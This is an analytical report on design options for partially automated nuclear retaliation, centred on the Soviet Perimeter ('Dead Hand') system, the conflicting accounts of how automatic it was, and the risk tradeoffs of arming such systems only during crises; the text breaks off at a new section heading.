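# Design options for partially automated nuclear retaliation

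## Which steps of nuclear retaliation can be given to a machine?

Nuclear retaliation is a nuclear strike in answer to a nuclear attack. Nuclear-armed states threaten it in the hope of never carrying it out. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), a guide to the American system, describes deterrence as preventing an attack by making sure that any aggressor faces unacceptable consequences. The threat depends on missiles that survive the first strike, and on people or machines that can notice the attack, order the reply and get the order to the forces while the attack is destroying the means of doing so. The people and equipment that do this are called nuclear command and control. In the United States they include more than 250 separate systems, from satellites to radios, and computers have been part of them since the late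 1950s. Under partial automation, some steps between attack and reply happen without a person and others wait for one.

### Why decapitation tempts states to automate

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, a rule that the National Security Council first wrote down in 1948, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*. North Korea has also been moving toward sole authority. Its revised constitution strengthens Kim Jong Un's authority over the nuclear forces, Cole (2026) reported in *North Korea drops new constitution*.

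Concentrating authority like this guards against a rogue general, but it also leaves an enemy with few people to target. Decapitation is an attack that kills the leaders who can order nuclear use, or cuts them off from their forces. If it succeeds, a state may have hundreds of working missiles and nobody authorised to fire them. There is little time to prevent such an attack. The first Soviet intercontinental missile, in 1957, could already reach the continental United States in under thirty minutes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* summarises the strategist Albert Wohlstetter's 1959 argument that a state must measure its deterrent by what would survive a first strike. That reasoning applies to the people who give the orders as much as to bombers and silos.

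A state can protect its chain of command without automation by scattering its command posts and putting some of them in aircraft. It can also delegate authority in advance, as Britain does through its prime minister's letters to submarine commanders. But an enemy may find the command posts, and delegation gives more people the power to start a nuclear war. A machine looks attractive by comparison because it can stay inactive in peacetime and act only when the leaders are gone.

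Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, describe Perimeter, the Soviet system often called Dead Hand, as one that would hand launch authority to a lower-level official if it could not reach the leadership during an attack. They also cite two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who want the United States to build its own. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, expect that the less a state trusts its ability to strike back, the more risk it will accept from automated systems meant to preserve that ability. This is plausible, but they offer it as a general expectation, and it rests on a few cases, chiefly Soviet and Chinese.

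### Six steps from attack to reply

This section divides retaliation into six steps: detect, assess, decide, release codes, transmit and launch. The Pentagon lists five functions of nuclear command and control, including peacetime work such as training and maintenance. *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (Harvey, 2024) lists four: detecting and characterising an attack, convening the president and senior advisers, sending out the authenticated decision, and keeping control of the surviving forces. The six steps suit the question of automation better because a machine may take over part of one of these broader functions and leave the rest to people.

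Machines already do most of the detection. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track the missile. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) calls the existing American technology semi-automated. People can also detect an attack, though crudely, as when a commander sees a nuclear explosion.

Assessment is judging whether the signal means an attack. In 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system wrongly reported five American missiles with its highest level of confidence. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the odds of a real attack to be about even and told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Software can also assess threats over a longer period, though automating assessment does not remove human error. The KGB built a program, VRYAN, to warn Soviet leaders when the balance of forces had shifted so far that they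 would have to strike first. Horowitz and colleagues note that intelligence officers tended to feed it reports that matched what the leadership already feared, and its output strengthened those fears.

A machine can carry out the third step, deciding, without being intelligent. A designer can write the decision beforehand as a rule, "if these conditions hold, launch", and a counter and a timer can apply it. Most of the automation that Horowitz and colleagues discuss is this older kind of software, which follows handwritten if-then rules. It has been used in nuclear operations for decades. It tends to work reliably in predictable settings but poorly in new ones, and few settings would be as new as a nuclear attack.

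Release codes are required to launch a weapon or to make a crew accept an order as genuine. A leader or an officer can hold them. A machine can also hold them and send them when specified conditions are met, either directly to the weapons or to a crew that must still act.

Automated transmission of launch orders dates back decades and has caused less argument. In 1968 the American Strategic Air Command brought into service a system that a person had to start, but that could then send the order on even if the enemy destroyed the command centres. Both superpowers also developed command rockets, missiles that carry a radio transmitter instead of a warhead and broadcast launch orders in flight. A crew can carry out the launch itself, or the missile can be built to fire when it receives a valid signal. Some of the preparation is automatic even where crews remain. Both Russia and the United States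 could reportedly switch all their missiles from peacetime settings to wartime targets in about ten seconds.

A machine could therefore carry out any of the six steps with fairly modest technology. People remain in the sequence because of a choice about which errors to risk.

### Two ways to fail

A retaliation system can make two kinds of error. A false launch is when it launches, or causes a launch, though no nuclear attack has taken place. A failed retaliation is when it does not launch after an attack it was built to answer.

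American officials have a similar pair of demands, which they call "always/never". The system must always carry out a president's order to launch, and it must never allow a launch by accident or without the president's authority. The political scientist Scott Sagan judged it effectively impossible to meet both in full. The two pairs differ slightly, because "always/never" doesn't rule out a president believing a false alarm and ordering a strike. That is perhaps the most likely kind of false launch, yet it meets both demands, since the order is authentic and the forces obey it.

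Suppose a computer orders retaliation once satellites report a set number of incoming missiles. Raising this threshold makes the computer less likely to retaliate against a false alarm but more likely to ignore a real attack. At a threshold of five, the Soviet false alarm of 1983 would have started a war. At twenty, the computer would have ignored that alarm, but it would also ignore a real attack by nineteen missiles on the capital and the main command posts. Any threshold in between is a compromise, because a missile count cannot distinguish a large fault from a small attack. A better sensor sometimes can, which makes both errors less likely, but the designer must still set a threshold and make the same tradeoff.

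Real attacks are also rare, so a more sensitive launch rule can do more harm than good even if it adds very few false launches. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a decapitating attack in any year is one in a thousand, and that a more sensitive rule would cut the chance of missing it from a half to a tenth. The new rule would then prevent, on average, four failed retaliations in ten thousand years. If it also added five false launches over the same period, it would make matters worse, even if the two errors were equally bad.

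That assumption is hard to defend. A false launch starts the war that the system exists to prevent, whereas a failure to retaliate does harm mainly if an enemy foresees it and attacks for that reason. Striking back after an attack does not bring back the dead. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, argued in 1960 that a president whose anger had time to cool would see that revenge could not undo the damage. Kahn also used to ask people to choose between a system that no enemy could defeat but that carried a one per cent risk of accidental war, and a system safe from accident but open to a clever attack. Most chose the second, according to John Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010), a digest of Kahn's books.

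Governments differ in which warning error they worry about more. Horowitz and colleagues, drawing on work by the China specialist Lora Saalman, report that American officials worry first about false alarms, while Chinese officials worry more about a real attack that their sensors miss. At the time, the Chinese side had less confidence in its early warning and in its forces' ability to survive a surprise attack, which would explain the difference.

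The timing of the launch rule matters as well as its threshold. A state can launch on warning, after sensors report incoming missiles but before any warhead has exploded, or it can wait for explosions. Much of the appeal of launch on warning is that it lets a state fire its land-based missiles before an enemy can destroy them. *Omnicide*, an extract from Ellsberg's memoir of his years as a consultant on American war plans, traces most of the danger of war by false alarm to these missiles, because their owners keep them ready to fire within minutes of a warning. A state that waits for explosions has better evidence, but by then it may have lost its leaders, its silos or its radio links. An automatic back-up could in principle make that risk acceptable. Former Soviet officers said this was the purpose of Perimeter, because leaders who trusted it would feel less pressure to fire on an ambiguous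 warning.

### Five moments for human judgment

Nearly every proposed design can claim to keep humans in control, because each gives a human some role. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that human launch authority is still a broad political principle and that states need to turn it into operational safeguards. A first step is to ask at which of five possible moments the human acts.

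The first step is writing the rules, and people do it. They choose the sensors, the threshold and the length of any delay years in advance, for an attack that nobody has seen. Even a fully automatic system depends on these human judgments, and programming mistakes can also be introduced at this step.

The next step is the arming order, which switches the system from dormant to ready before anyone has confirmed an attack. The person who gives it knows the state of the crisis and can judge whether an attack is likely, but has no attack to examine yet.

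At the confirmation step, a person judges whether a sensor warning is real, as Petrov did in 1983. This requires knowledge that the sensors don't provide, such as whether a nuclear power would start a war with only five missiles.

The last two moments, launch and cancellation, can both involve an officer at a console with a few minutes to act, but they differ in what happens if the officer does nothing. If the design requires a person to launch, the missiles stay in place when the crew is dead, absent or undecided, so inaction risks failed retaliation. Engineers and lawyers often call this having a human "in the loop". If a person can only cancel, which they often call having a human "on the loop", the missiles launch unless someone intervenes, and inaction risks a false launch.

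### From one head of state to the Doomsday Machine

At one end of the range, a head of state decides everything, and the American system comes close to this. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), if sensors detected an attack, the president would join an emergency conference with the secretary of defense and military commanders. The president may ask for advice, but the advisers must pass on and carry out the president's order. Even in this system machines detect the attack, so the president would know of it only through instruments and the officers who read them.

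Herman Kahn described the opposite extreme, full automation, in his book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), which Air Force Magazine later excerpted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). He asked readers to imagine a device, costing perhaps 10 billion dollars, whose only function is to destroy all human life. It sits thousands of feet underground and is connected to a computer that monitors hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs explode over the country, the device goes off. People write this rule in advance, and the machine carries out every step after that without them.

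Kahn invented the machine in order to reject it. He held that a deterrent should have six properties: it should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accident, and controllable. The machine does very well on the first three, since an enemy could neither outlive it nor talk its owners out of using it. Kahn also thought it fairly cheap, and he conceded that, programming errors aside, it would seem the ideal deterrent against a direct attack. But it is not controllable. Deterrence may fail however good the machine is, and then it "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". Kahn thought that putting a person in charge of the trigger would not make the machine acceptable, because no country would pay billions to give a few individuals that power over the whole world.

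The first objection is to the scale of the killing, and the second is to the absence of human control. Only the second applies directly to automated retaliation as states have pursued it, which fires ordinary nuclear weapons at the attacker. Such retaliation is closer to another of Kahn's inventions, the Homicide Pact Machine, which would automatically destroy both sides if deterrence failed. Kahn thought this machine had many of the same drawbacks in milder form, but was more dangerous in one respect because people had stopped finding the idea bizarre.

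Kahn was also confident that neither superpower would build a Doomsday Machine. Ellsberg, his former colleague at RAND, thinks that both did. He means the whole system of people, electronics, plans and training on each side, which a false alarm could set off and which could end most human life through the smoke from burning cities. If he is right, a human in the sequence might not prevent the outcome Kahn feared, depending on what that person can know and do in the time available.

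The designs between the two ends divide the six steps in different ways, and a state can combine several of these designs. Accounts of Perimeter describe such a combination, in which the system is activated in a crisis, sensors detect nuclear explosions, and a duty crew of officers in a protected post must act before the system can launch.

| Design | How it works |
|---|---|
| Arming order | The system stays dormant until a person switches it to ready in a crisis |
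| Default launch with veto | Launch follows automatically unless a person stops it in time |
| Detonation confirmation | The system cannot launch until sensors have registered nuclear explosions on home territory |
| Voting rule (k-of-n) | An attack counts as detected only when at least k of n sensors report it |
| Relay of orders | Equipment such as a command rocket passes on a launch order that leaders have given |
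| Relay of authority | Equipment passes the authority to launch to a surviving duty crew |

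## What is known about Perimeter, the system the Soviet Union built?

The Soviet Union's Perimeter is the only partially automated retaliation system that a state is known to have deployed, and most of what researchers know about it comes from a few retired officers and officials. It originated in a dispute in the late 1960s between the rival bureaus that designed Soviet missiles. They disagreed about which weapons to build, and therefore about how the country would fight a nuclear war. A government commission settled the dispute by recommending a "deep second strike", in which Soviet forces would absorb an attack before retaliating, according to Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025).

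Soviet planners also considered launch on warning and rejected it. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, so waiting would have been less damaging than it might seem. Soviet radars, which were on Soviet territory, would have detected incoming missiles too late to leave much time for a decision.

Waiting left the Soviet Union vulnerable to decapitation because authority was highly centralised. From Brezhnev's time, Soviet leaders feared that American missiles could kill them within minutes, according to *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, a page by the journalist David Hoffman about his book *The Dead Hand*. Planners therefore wanted reserve command posts and several separate ways to send a launch order. They also worried about unauthorised launches. Podvig reports that one of their design criteria was to make such a launch about as unlikely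 as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

Engineers began work on Perimeter's command rocket in 1974 and first flew it in 1979. *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026) dates the system's entry into combat service to January 1985. Vitaly Katayev, an adviser on defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee, remembered it as "definitely operational" by the early 1980s. The 1985 date seems more likely because test flights went on until 1986, though parts of the system may have been working by the early 1980s.

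Most Western writers use both "Perimeter" and "Dead Hand" to mean the whole arrangement for retaliating without the leadership. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, uses "Perimeter" only for the command rockets and their equipment, which are one of several channels for a launch order. The press often describes Object 1335, a bunker inside a mountain in the Urals, as Perimeter's headquarters, but Podvig describes it as one of several reserve command posts. People disagree about how automatic Perimeter was partly because they are describing different parts of this arrangement.

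### How outsiders learned of it

Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for American Minuteman missiles, disclosed the system in the *New York Times* on 8 October 1993. For *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), he had interviewed Russians who designed and operated it, and American officials had corroborated key details. The *Independent* repeated the claim the next day and referred to *Dr Strangelove*, the 1964 film in which a Soviet doomsday machine destroys the world. The comparison is still common. According to Khodorkovsky, Blair's source was Colonel Valery Yarynich, who had worked on Soviet nuclear command and control.

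The Pentagon was hearing about the system around the same time through a contractor, BDM, which was interviewing former Soviet officials for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, first made the interviews public in 2009 with *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

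The accounts are less independent than their number suggests. The fullest technical outline is *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book on Russian nuclear forces that Podvig edited. A note to the chapter says there is "almost no information" about the Russian command system, and lists as its main sources a 1995 book by Blair and two works by Yarynich, a well-placed colonel. Podvig's 2025 paper also relies heavily on Yarynich, chiefly on his 2003 book *C3: Nuclear Command, Control, Cooperation*, so when these authors agree, they may all be repeating him.

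### Three conditions for launching without the leadership

In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order until the leadership issued what Russian specialists call the preliminary command. This arming order connected the links of the command system so that a launch order could pass through them. In the usual sequence, according to Podvig, the early-warning system raised an alarm, officers checked it, and the duty officer at the General Staff, which ran the Soviet armed forces and now runs Russia's, set up a conference call. The call probably had to include the head of state, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they sent the preliminary command from portable terminals, the "nuclear suitcases".

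No missiles would launch at that point. The General Staff would wait for confirmation of the attack, which its planners expected to come from nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Any leaders still alive could then decide whether to retaliate. They might have treated a single explosion as an accident and not retaliated.

If the leaders were dead or out of reach, a command centre could send the order without them. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* sets three conditions:

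1. The supreme commander, meaning the head of state in the role of commander-in-chief, has authorised this kind of retaliation in advance.
2. The command system's equipment confirms that it has lost contact with the supreme commander.
3. A network of detectors has recorded nuclear explosions on national territory.

When all three conditions held, the centre could launch with its own release codes. This requirement meant that a broken cable could not start a war, and neither could an accidental explosion at a Soviet base while the leaders were still in contact. But if a surprise attack killed the leaders before they had authorised anything, the first condition would not have been met and the back-up would have had no authority to act.

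Yarynich gave a more mechanical version of the sequence in a 2009 interview. Once switched on, the system checked for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it found them, it checked whether any link to the General Staff's war room was still open. If a link was open and between fifteen minutes and an hour passed with no further sign of attack, the system shut down, on the assumption that someone able to order retaliation was still alive. If no link was open, it passed launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

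These versions differ over who must have fallen silent before a launch. The 2001 chapter requires lost contact with the supreme commander, and allows the General Staff's central command post to launch in that event. In Podvig's 2025 paper, the reserve post must establish that both the leadership and the central command post are gone. Yarynich mentioned only the General Staff. No public Soviet document settles the point. Other details in the 2001 chapter are also uncertain: the detectors "apparently" included seismic ones, and the advance authorisation "probably" went out with the preliminary command. The three conditions are the best available reconstruction, but they remain unconfirmed.

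### Who, or what, gave the order?

Blair's article is the main source for the idea of a nearly automatic system. According to Blair, the General Staff activates a radio station near Moscow by sending it part of the codes that unlock the missiles. Electronic devices at the station then check for a break in communications and for nearby nuclear explosions, assemble a launch order with codes, and transmit it to the command rockets. A small team must be present for "certain mechanical procedures", but the rest is "totally automated".

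Yarynich was Blair's source, but he disagreed that people mattered so little. He replied in the *New York Times* in February 1994 under the title "The Doomsday Machine's Safety Catch". Khodorkovsky summarises him as saying that command rockets could pass an order to missiles that would fire without their crews, but that people in a protected command post made the final decision. Hoffman similarly said in a 2009 radio interview that three duty officers in a deep, globe-shaped bunker would have to decide whether to launch the rockets.

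*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* gives Perimeter an even smaller role, as a reserve communication channel whose rockets launch on a human order from the central command centre or one of the reserve centres.

The former officials whom Hines and colleagues interviewed did not agree either:

| Official | Position | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin | Former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces | A system existed that leaders would activate only in a crisis. It would then launch all missiles automatically when sensors registered light, radioactivity and overpressure |
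| Andrian Danilevich | Adviser on doctrine to the chief of the General Staff, 1984–1990 | The military considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous |
| Vitaly Katayev | Central Committee adviser on defence industry | The system was in operation but not completely automatic, and people had to activate it in a crisis |
| Viktor Surikov | Deputy director of a leading missile research institute, 1976–1992 | Engineers designed an automatic system with seismic, light and radiation sensors, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev rejected it on Korobushin's advice |

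Korobushin said the automatic system existed, which is odd because Surikov named him as the man who advised against it. Korobushin may have been describing only the last step, since silo missiles could fire without their crews once a command rocket had signalled to them, whether a person or a machine had launched the rocket. That is a guess, and faulty memory would explain the conflict equally well.

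On balance, the evidence suggests that Perimeter required a person to give the order. Yarynich, who knew the system at first hand, said so, and Blair moved towards that view. By 2007 he was describing it as built for "semi-automatic" retaliation, as quoted in Slate. A Soviet memorandum from the 1980s also supports this view, since it contains a complaint that the leadership had neglected a proposal for automatic operation.

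Blair's "small team" and Hoffman's three officers could easily be the same people, so the two accounts may be closer than they look. They disagree about whether those people were free to refuse, and the record doesn't settle the question. Podvig concludes that someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation, but writes that the operators' degree of autonomy is "unknown". The duty crew could have been ordered to use their judgment, or to turn a key when a light came on.

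Podvig has since asked whether it matters if an operator turns the key when a red light comes on or the signal goes straight to the circuit. It hardly matters if the crew always obeys the light, but it matters a good deal if one officer in the bunker might doubt the light and not turn the key. Podvig is more worried about automation earlier in the sequence, when officers assess the warning and leaders issue the preliminary command, because people at those stages can also act automatically.

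### The automatic version that the Soviet Union rejected

Soviet designers planned a version of Perimeter that used default launch with veto, so nobody in the bunker would have had to give an order. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* says the supreme commander could have activated Perimeter's command post at the first signs of an attack, before anyone had detected a nuclear strike. Activation would have started a countdown. If no order to stop reached the command post within a set period, it would have launched the command rockets automatically.

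The plan assured the leaders that retaliation would go ahead if they died and that they could cancel it if the alarm proved false. But they could cancel it only if the stop order got through. The command post could not tell whether the leaders were dead or had only lost their radio link, and it would have launched in either case. As the chapter outlines it, the plan did not require a nuclear explosion before launch.

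The officials who approved Perimeter for deployment reportedly rejected the automatic mode as potentially dangerous because there was a chance that nobody would be able to stop the countdown once it had begun. According to the chapter, the Soviet Union "by all indications" never deployed a version of Perimeter that allowed this mode.

The sensor-triggered system that Surikov remembered sounds like a different design, since it would have launched on evidence of explosions rather than on silence, but it may be the same project remembered differently. Danilevich said automatic triggers were also dropped because better early warning and readier missiles had made them unnecessary. All of these men were speaking after the decision to drop them, which reflects well on the people who made it.

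The memorandum is better evidence because its author had no reason to make the Soviet leadership look cautious. Oleg Belyakov, head of the Central Committee's defence industry department, complained that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation had not received enough attention. Under this proposal, the leaders would switch the system to automatic during a "threatening period", when war seemed close, and tell the adversary they had done so. He would hardly have lobbied for a mode that was already in use, so the leadership had not adopted the idea, though it still had a powerful supporter after Perimeter's designers had considered it.

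Podvig infers from the Soviet documents that the command system "has never operated in this mode". The documents don't fully support that claim, because a memorandum from the 1980s is good evidence about the years before it was written but no evidence about the decades since.

### Its present state

Russian officials have confirmed that Perimeter still exists but have said little about how it works. In 2011 Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the missile forces, told a newspaper that it was operational. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a retired chief of the missile forces' main staff, warned that it might become ineffective after the American withdrawal from the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. On 31 July 2025 the former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the Dead Hand as a threat in an online quarrel with Donald Trump, but revealed nothing new about the system. Trump announced the next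 day that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move.

Much more became public in September 2026 with *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026), an investigation by the Danish outlet Danwatch with *The Sunday Times* and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group. It drew on a collection of more than two million procurement documents. The Russian military had placed thousands of orders for Object 1335 from 2018 onwards. By 2024 it had bought more than 600 kilometres of electric cable and enough steel for three Eiffel Towers.

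The construction is therefore well documented, but the claim that the bunker was "reactivated" is not. Danwatch writes that analysts had believed for decades that the bunker was dormant. Podvig replied that the system could not have been reactivated because it was never switched off. He pointed to a poster that the Dossier Center had found on the history of the military unit that runs the bunker. According to the poster, the first proposals for the command post date from 1975–1980, construction began in 1982, and work continues under presidential decrees. Podvig thinks the upgrade probably expanded the bunker's capabilities, but he sees no sign that its function has changed.

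Russian state media responded in different ways. *Russia has modernised the Perimeter nuclear retaliation system* (Yesina, 2026), in the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, relayed the journalists' findings with little sign of objection. Two days later, *Secret bunker, "dead hand" and new Russian nuclear weapons* (Ikodinović, 2026), on the Serbian site of the state outlet Sputnik, dismissed the reports of a reactivation as untrue.

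Russia's reasons for doing the work have only been inferred. Yesina quotes the American nonproliferation expert Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks Russia is worried about growing American capabilities, and a Norwegian military academic who links the upgrade to the American use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran. Podvig sees no sign of paranoia, since any nuclear power needs a command system that can survive an attack. The orders began in 2018, so the strikes on Iran cannot have prompted the project, though they may have affected its later stages.

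The most important recent statement comes from Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who helped develop Perimeter and returned in the mid-2000s to lead work on a new control component. Khalin wrote in a newspaper for missile-force veterans that Russia's leaders now had the technical means to retaliate "both in automated and in automatic mode". Khodorkovsky, an exiled opponent of the Kremlin who founded the Dossier Center, explains that in automated mode a person makes the final decision, while in automatic mode the leaders still have to switch the system on, but it can then proceed to launch without another human decision.

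Khodorkovsky presents this as a result of the modernisation. Podvig answers that the capability already existed in the 1980s, which is hard to reconcile with the 2001 chapter's claim that the Soviet Union never deployed a version able to launch automatically. Both could be right if the equipment had an automatic setting that the military never put into service, but this explanation appears in neither source. Khalin's sentence describes what the equipment can do, but no public document shows whether Russian leaders have ever approved the automatic mode for use in a crisis.

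## What changes if people must arm the system, or can still stop it?

Even in the automatic mode that Khalin described, Russia's leaders would first have to switch the system on. Requiring an arming order lets a state keep the system dormant for most of the year. A state can also keep people involved through default launch with veto, in which the system launches at the end of a countdown unless someone stops it. People can prevent a false launch in both designs, but with a veto they have to act in time rather than simply leave the system unarmed.

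### What an arming order hands over

An order to arm the system can provide a working connection to the weapons, permission to use it, or the codes that unlock them. The Soviet preliminary command provided the connection. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, only the supreme commander could issue it, and duty crews who received it also took steps to ensure they could carry out any launch order that followed.

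Even if the supreme commander's advance authorisation went out with the preliminary command, the two are separate, and a leader might well want to send one without the other. Connecting the network saves time in a crisis and leaves the decision with the leader, but an advance authorisation gives up that decision if certain conditions are met.

In Blair's account, the arming order also carried part of the unlock codes, which the General Staff normally withheld so that lower levels could not launch without authority. Blair calls this a "fail deadly" message. The name reverses the engineering term "fail-safe", which describes equipment that becomes harmless when something breaks. The General Staff sent such a message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to the radio station near Moscow during an exercise on 13 November 1984.

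Leaders can undo some of these transfers by disconnecting a network or withdrawing a permission, as long as their message gets through. A code that has already arrived is harder to take back, because leaders must either rely on the station to delete it or change the locks that accept it.

The two accounts also differ over who arms the system. In Blair's account, the General Staff sends the message, while in the chapter only the supreme commander can give the preliminary command. Both could be right if the General Staff was acting on the supreme commander's order. But Blair also wrote that the military in both Russia and the United States physically held all the codes needed for an all-out attack. If so, officers followed a rule requiring the political leader's consent to arming, but the equipment did not enforce it.

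### The "missile attack" signal

Soviet engineers also built in a check on the leaders themselves. Even after the preliminary command, the supreme commander could not send a launch order or the release codes until the early-warning system had transmitted a "missile attack" signal. Normally the signal required satellites to detect the launches and radars to confirm them. The satellites did not cover every possible launch site, so the radars could also produce the signal alone, probably under somewhat stricter criteria and after tracking the missiles for longer.

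In a Soviet first strike, there would have been no incoming missiles to detect, so staff at the General Staff's central command post would have had to generate the signal by hand. The supreme commander and the defence minister would both have had to order it. This arrangement was meant to stop a supreme commander from starting a nuclear war alone. The American system has no equivalent, since the president can order a strike without anyone else's agreement.

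The check is much weaker against a false alarm. If satellites and radars both err, the early-warning system itself supplies the signal, which removes the obstacle just when leaders are most likely to want to launch. Requiring radar confirmation helps because it should stop an alarm like the one in 1983, which came from satellites alone.

It is also unclear whether the rule that two people must agree applied to the back-up command post, which would act after the leaders' deaths. The chapter's three conditions for launching without the leadership do not include the "missile attack" signal, and evidence of nuclear explosions seems to take its place. The rule may therefore have applied only while the leaders were alive.

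### How much risk does arming only in a crisis remove?

One might expect a system that is off for almost the whole year to carry almost none of the risk. In *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a RAND study of how nuclear war could start by mistake, Barrett (2016) uses a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the events that must come first. For Perimeter to launch by mistake, the leaders must perceive a crisis and activate the system, the system must register false signs of an attack, and the operator must let the launch proceed. All of these must happen, so the chance of the accident is the product of their chances.

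But the chance of each event depends on the events before it, and a crisis makes several of the later ones more likely. In Barrett's imagined Perimeter accident, heavy traffic and cyberattacks degrade the bunker's communications during the crisis, so links may fail while the leaders are alive. Similarly, in Barrett's model of ordinary early warning, officers have time to dismiss a minor alarm in calm periods, but in a crisis the leaders may feel they must decide before the officers finish checking it.

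An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that a state arms its system for 10 days a year, all of them during crises, and that a false trigger is 30 times likelier on a crisis day than on a calm one. Let *r* be the small chance of a false trigger on a calm day. The yearly risk is then:

- armed all year: 355 × *r* + 10 × 30*r* = 655*r*
- armed only in crises: 10 × 30*r* = 300*r*

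Arming the system only in crises leaves about 46 per cent of the risk of constant arming (300/655). An estimate based only on the number of days armed would be 3 per cent, because 10 days are about 3 per cent of a year.

The answer depends heavily on the figure of 30, for which there is no public measurement. With the same 10 days, other values give these results:

| How much likelier a false trigger is on a crisis day | Share of the constant-arming risk that remains |
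|---|---|
| Equally likely | 3% |
| 10 times | 22% |
| 30 times | 46% |
| 100 times | 74% |

These are false triggers, not false launches, because a duty crew might still refuse to act. But a crew that has spent a week expecting war is probably more willing to trust the equipment, so the share of false launches that remains could be higher than the table suggests.

The arming order still looks worthwhile, because real attacks also cluster in crises. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* judges the probability of an unprovoked nuclear strike to have been minimal even at the worst moments of the Cold War. If, say, nine in ten decapitating attacks came after a crisis had led the state to arm the system, the state would keep 90 per cent of its protection while running 46 per cent of the risk.

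### Arming too late, by mistake or for too long

The protection that the state gives up is against a surprise attack that kills the leaders before they have armed anything.

Soviet planners took this case seriously despite thinking it unlikely. In a surprise attack, the "missile attack" signal would have activated the leaders' communication terminals and helped switch the command network into combat mode, so that the leaders could still issue the preliminary command. General Varfolomei Korobushin told Hines and colleagues that satellites could detect an attack about 30 minutes before impact and that radars would confirm it about 14 minutes before. A decision then took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites. By those figures, the leaders would have had time to arm the system, and even to launch, if the warning system worked and the missiles came from far away. The officials also worried about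 American Pershing II missiles in Europe. Vitaly Katayev told the same interviewers that the Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles, so their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow.

Leaders can also arm the system by mistake. Arming is a smaller commitment than launching, so they may do it on weaker evidence. The other side may not even think there is a crisis. Barrett gives the example of Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that Soviet leaders temporarily misread as cover for a nuclear strike. If the Soviet Union had armed an automatic system that week, NATO would have had no particular reason to avoid actions that could look like an attack.

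An adversary that notices the arming may take it for preparation to strike first. The Soviet command could raise its forces to high alert by dispersing mobile missiles, sending submarines to sea and loading bombers with nuclear weapons. According to the chapter, declaring high alert is potentially destabilising because the other side could read it as willingness to use the weapons. Connecting a command network is much harder to see from outside, but it would probably happen alongside these visible steps.

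On 27 February 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Vladimir Putin ordered the country's nuclear forces into a "special regime of combat duty" (Bugos, 2022, *Putin Orders Russian Nuclear Weapons on Higher Alert*). Experts disagreed about what this meant. Podvig's "best guess", in Defense One's *What Just Happened With Putin's Nuclear Forces?* (2022), was that Putin had made the command system able to transmit launch orders, which it normally cannot do. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment believed that the higher alert applied to a select group of people and units. According to the PIR Center, a Russian research group on nuclear policy, the order was thought to involve organisational measures such as strengthened duty shifts.

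The United States reacted calmly. An American defence official called the order escalatory, but the military command saw no need to change its nuclear posture, and Washington cancelled a planned test of a Minuteman III missile. This is only partly reassuring, because American and Russian forces were not fighting each other. If they had been, an order that might have meant either adding staff or connecting the launch network would have been much harder to ignore.

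A former officer of Russia's nuclear forces who fled the country told the BBC that his base went on combat alert on the first day of the war, before Putin's public order. The heightened readiness ended within two to three weeks, according to buzb.uz's *A fugitive Russian officer revealed military secrets*, which relayed the interview. This is one man's account of one base and does not cover the command network, but it suggests that the 10 days in the example above may be too short. With 14 to 21 armed days in the year and the same multiplier of 30, the share of risk that remains rises from 46 per cent to between 54 and 65 per cent.

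The system may also stay armed for much longer than anyone intended, because a rule that allows arming only in a crisis offers little protection when officials think the crisis has lasted for years. Korobushin told his interviewer that the Dead Hand was to be activated only in a crisis. Katayev, who was in the room, remarked that his department of the Central Committee had considered the early 1980s "a crisis period, a pre-wartime period" and had kept someone on duty every night. Neither man said that the leadership had armed the system in those years.

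In the invented example, a full year of armed crisis would carry a risk of 365 × 30*r*, or 10,950*r*, almost 17 times the risk of leaving the system armed throughout an ordinary year with only 10 crisis days. If the leaders forgot to disarm the system for 60 calm days after a crisis, they would add only 60*r* to the original 300*r*. The total would rise from 46 to 55 per cent of the risk of leaving the system armed throughout the ordinary year. Barrett adds that a system left on in calm periods would still carry some risk of a false launch even if crises stopped altogether.

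### When silence means launch

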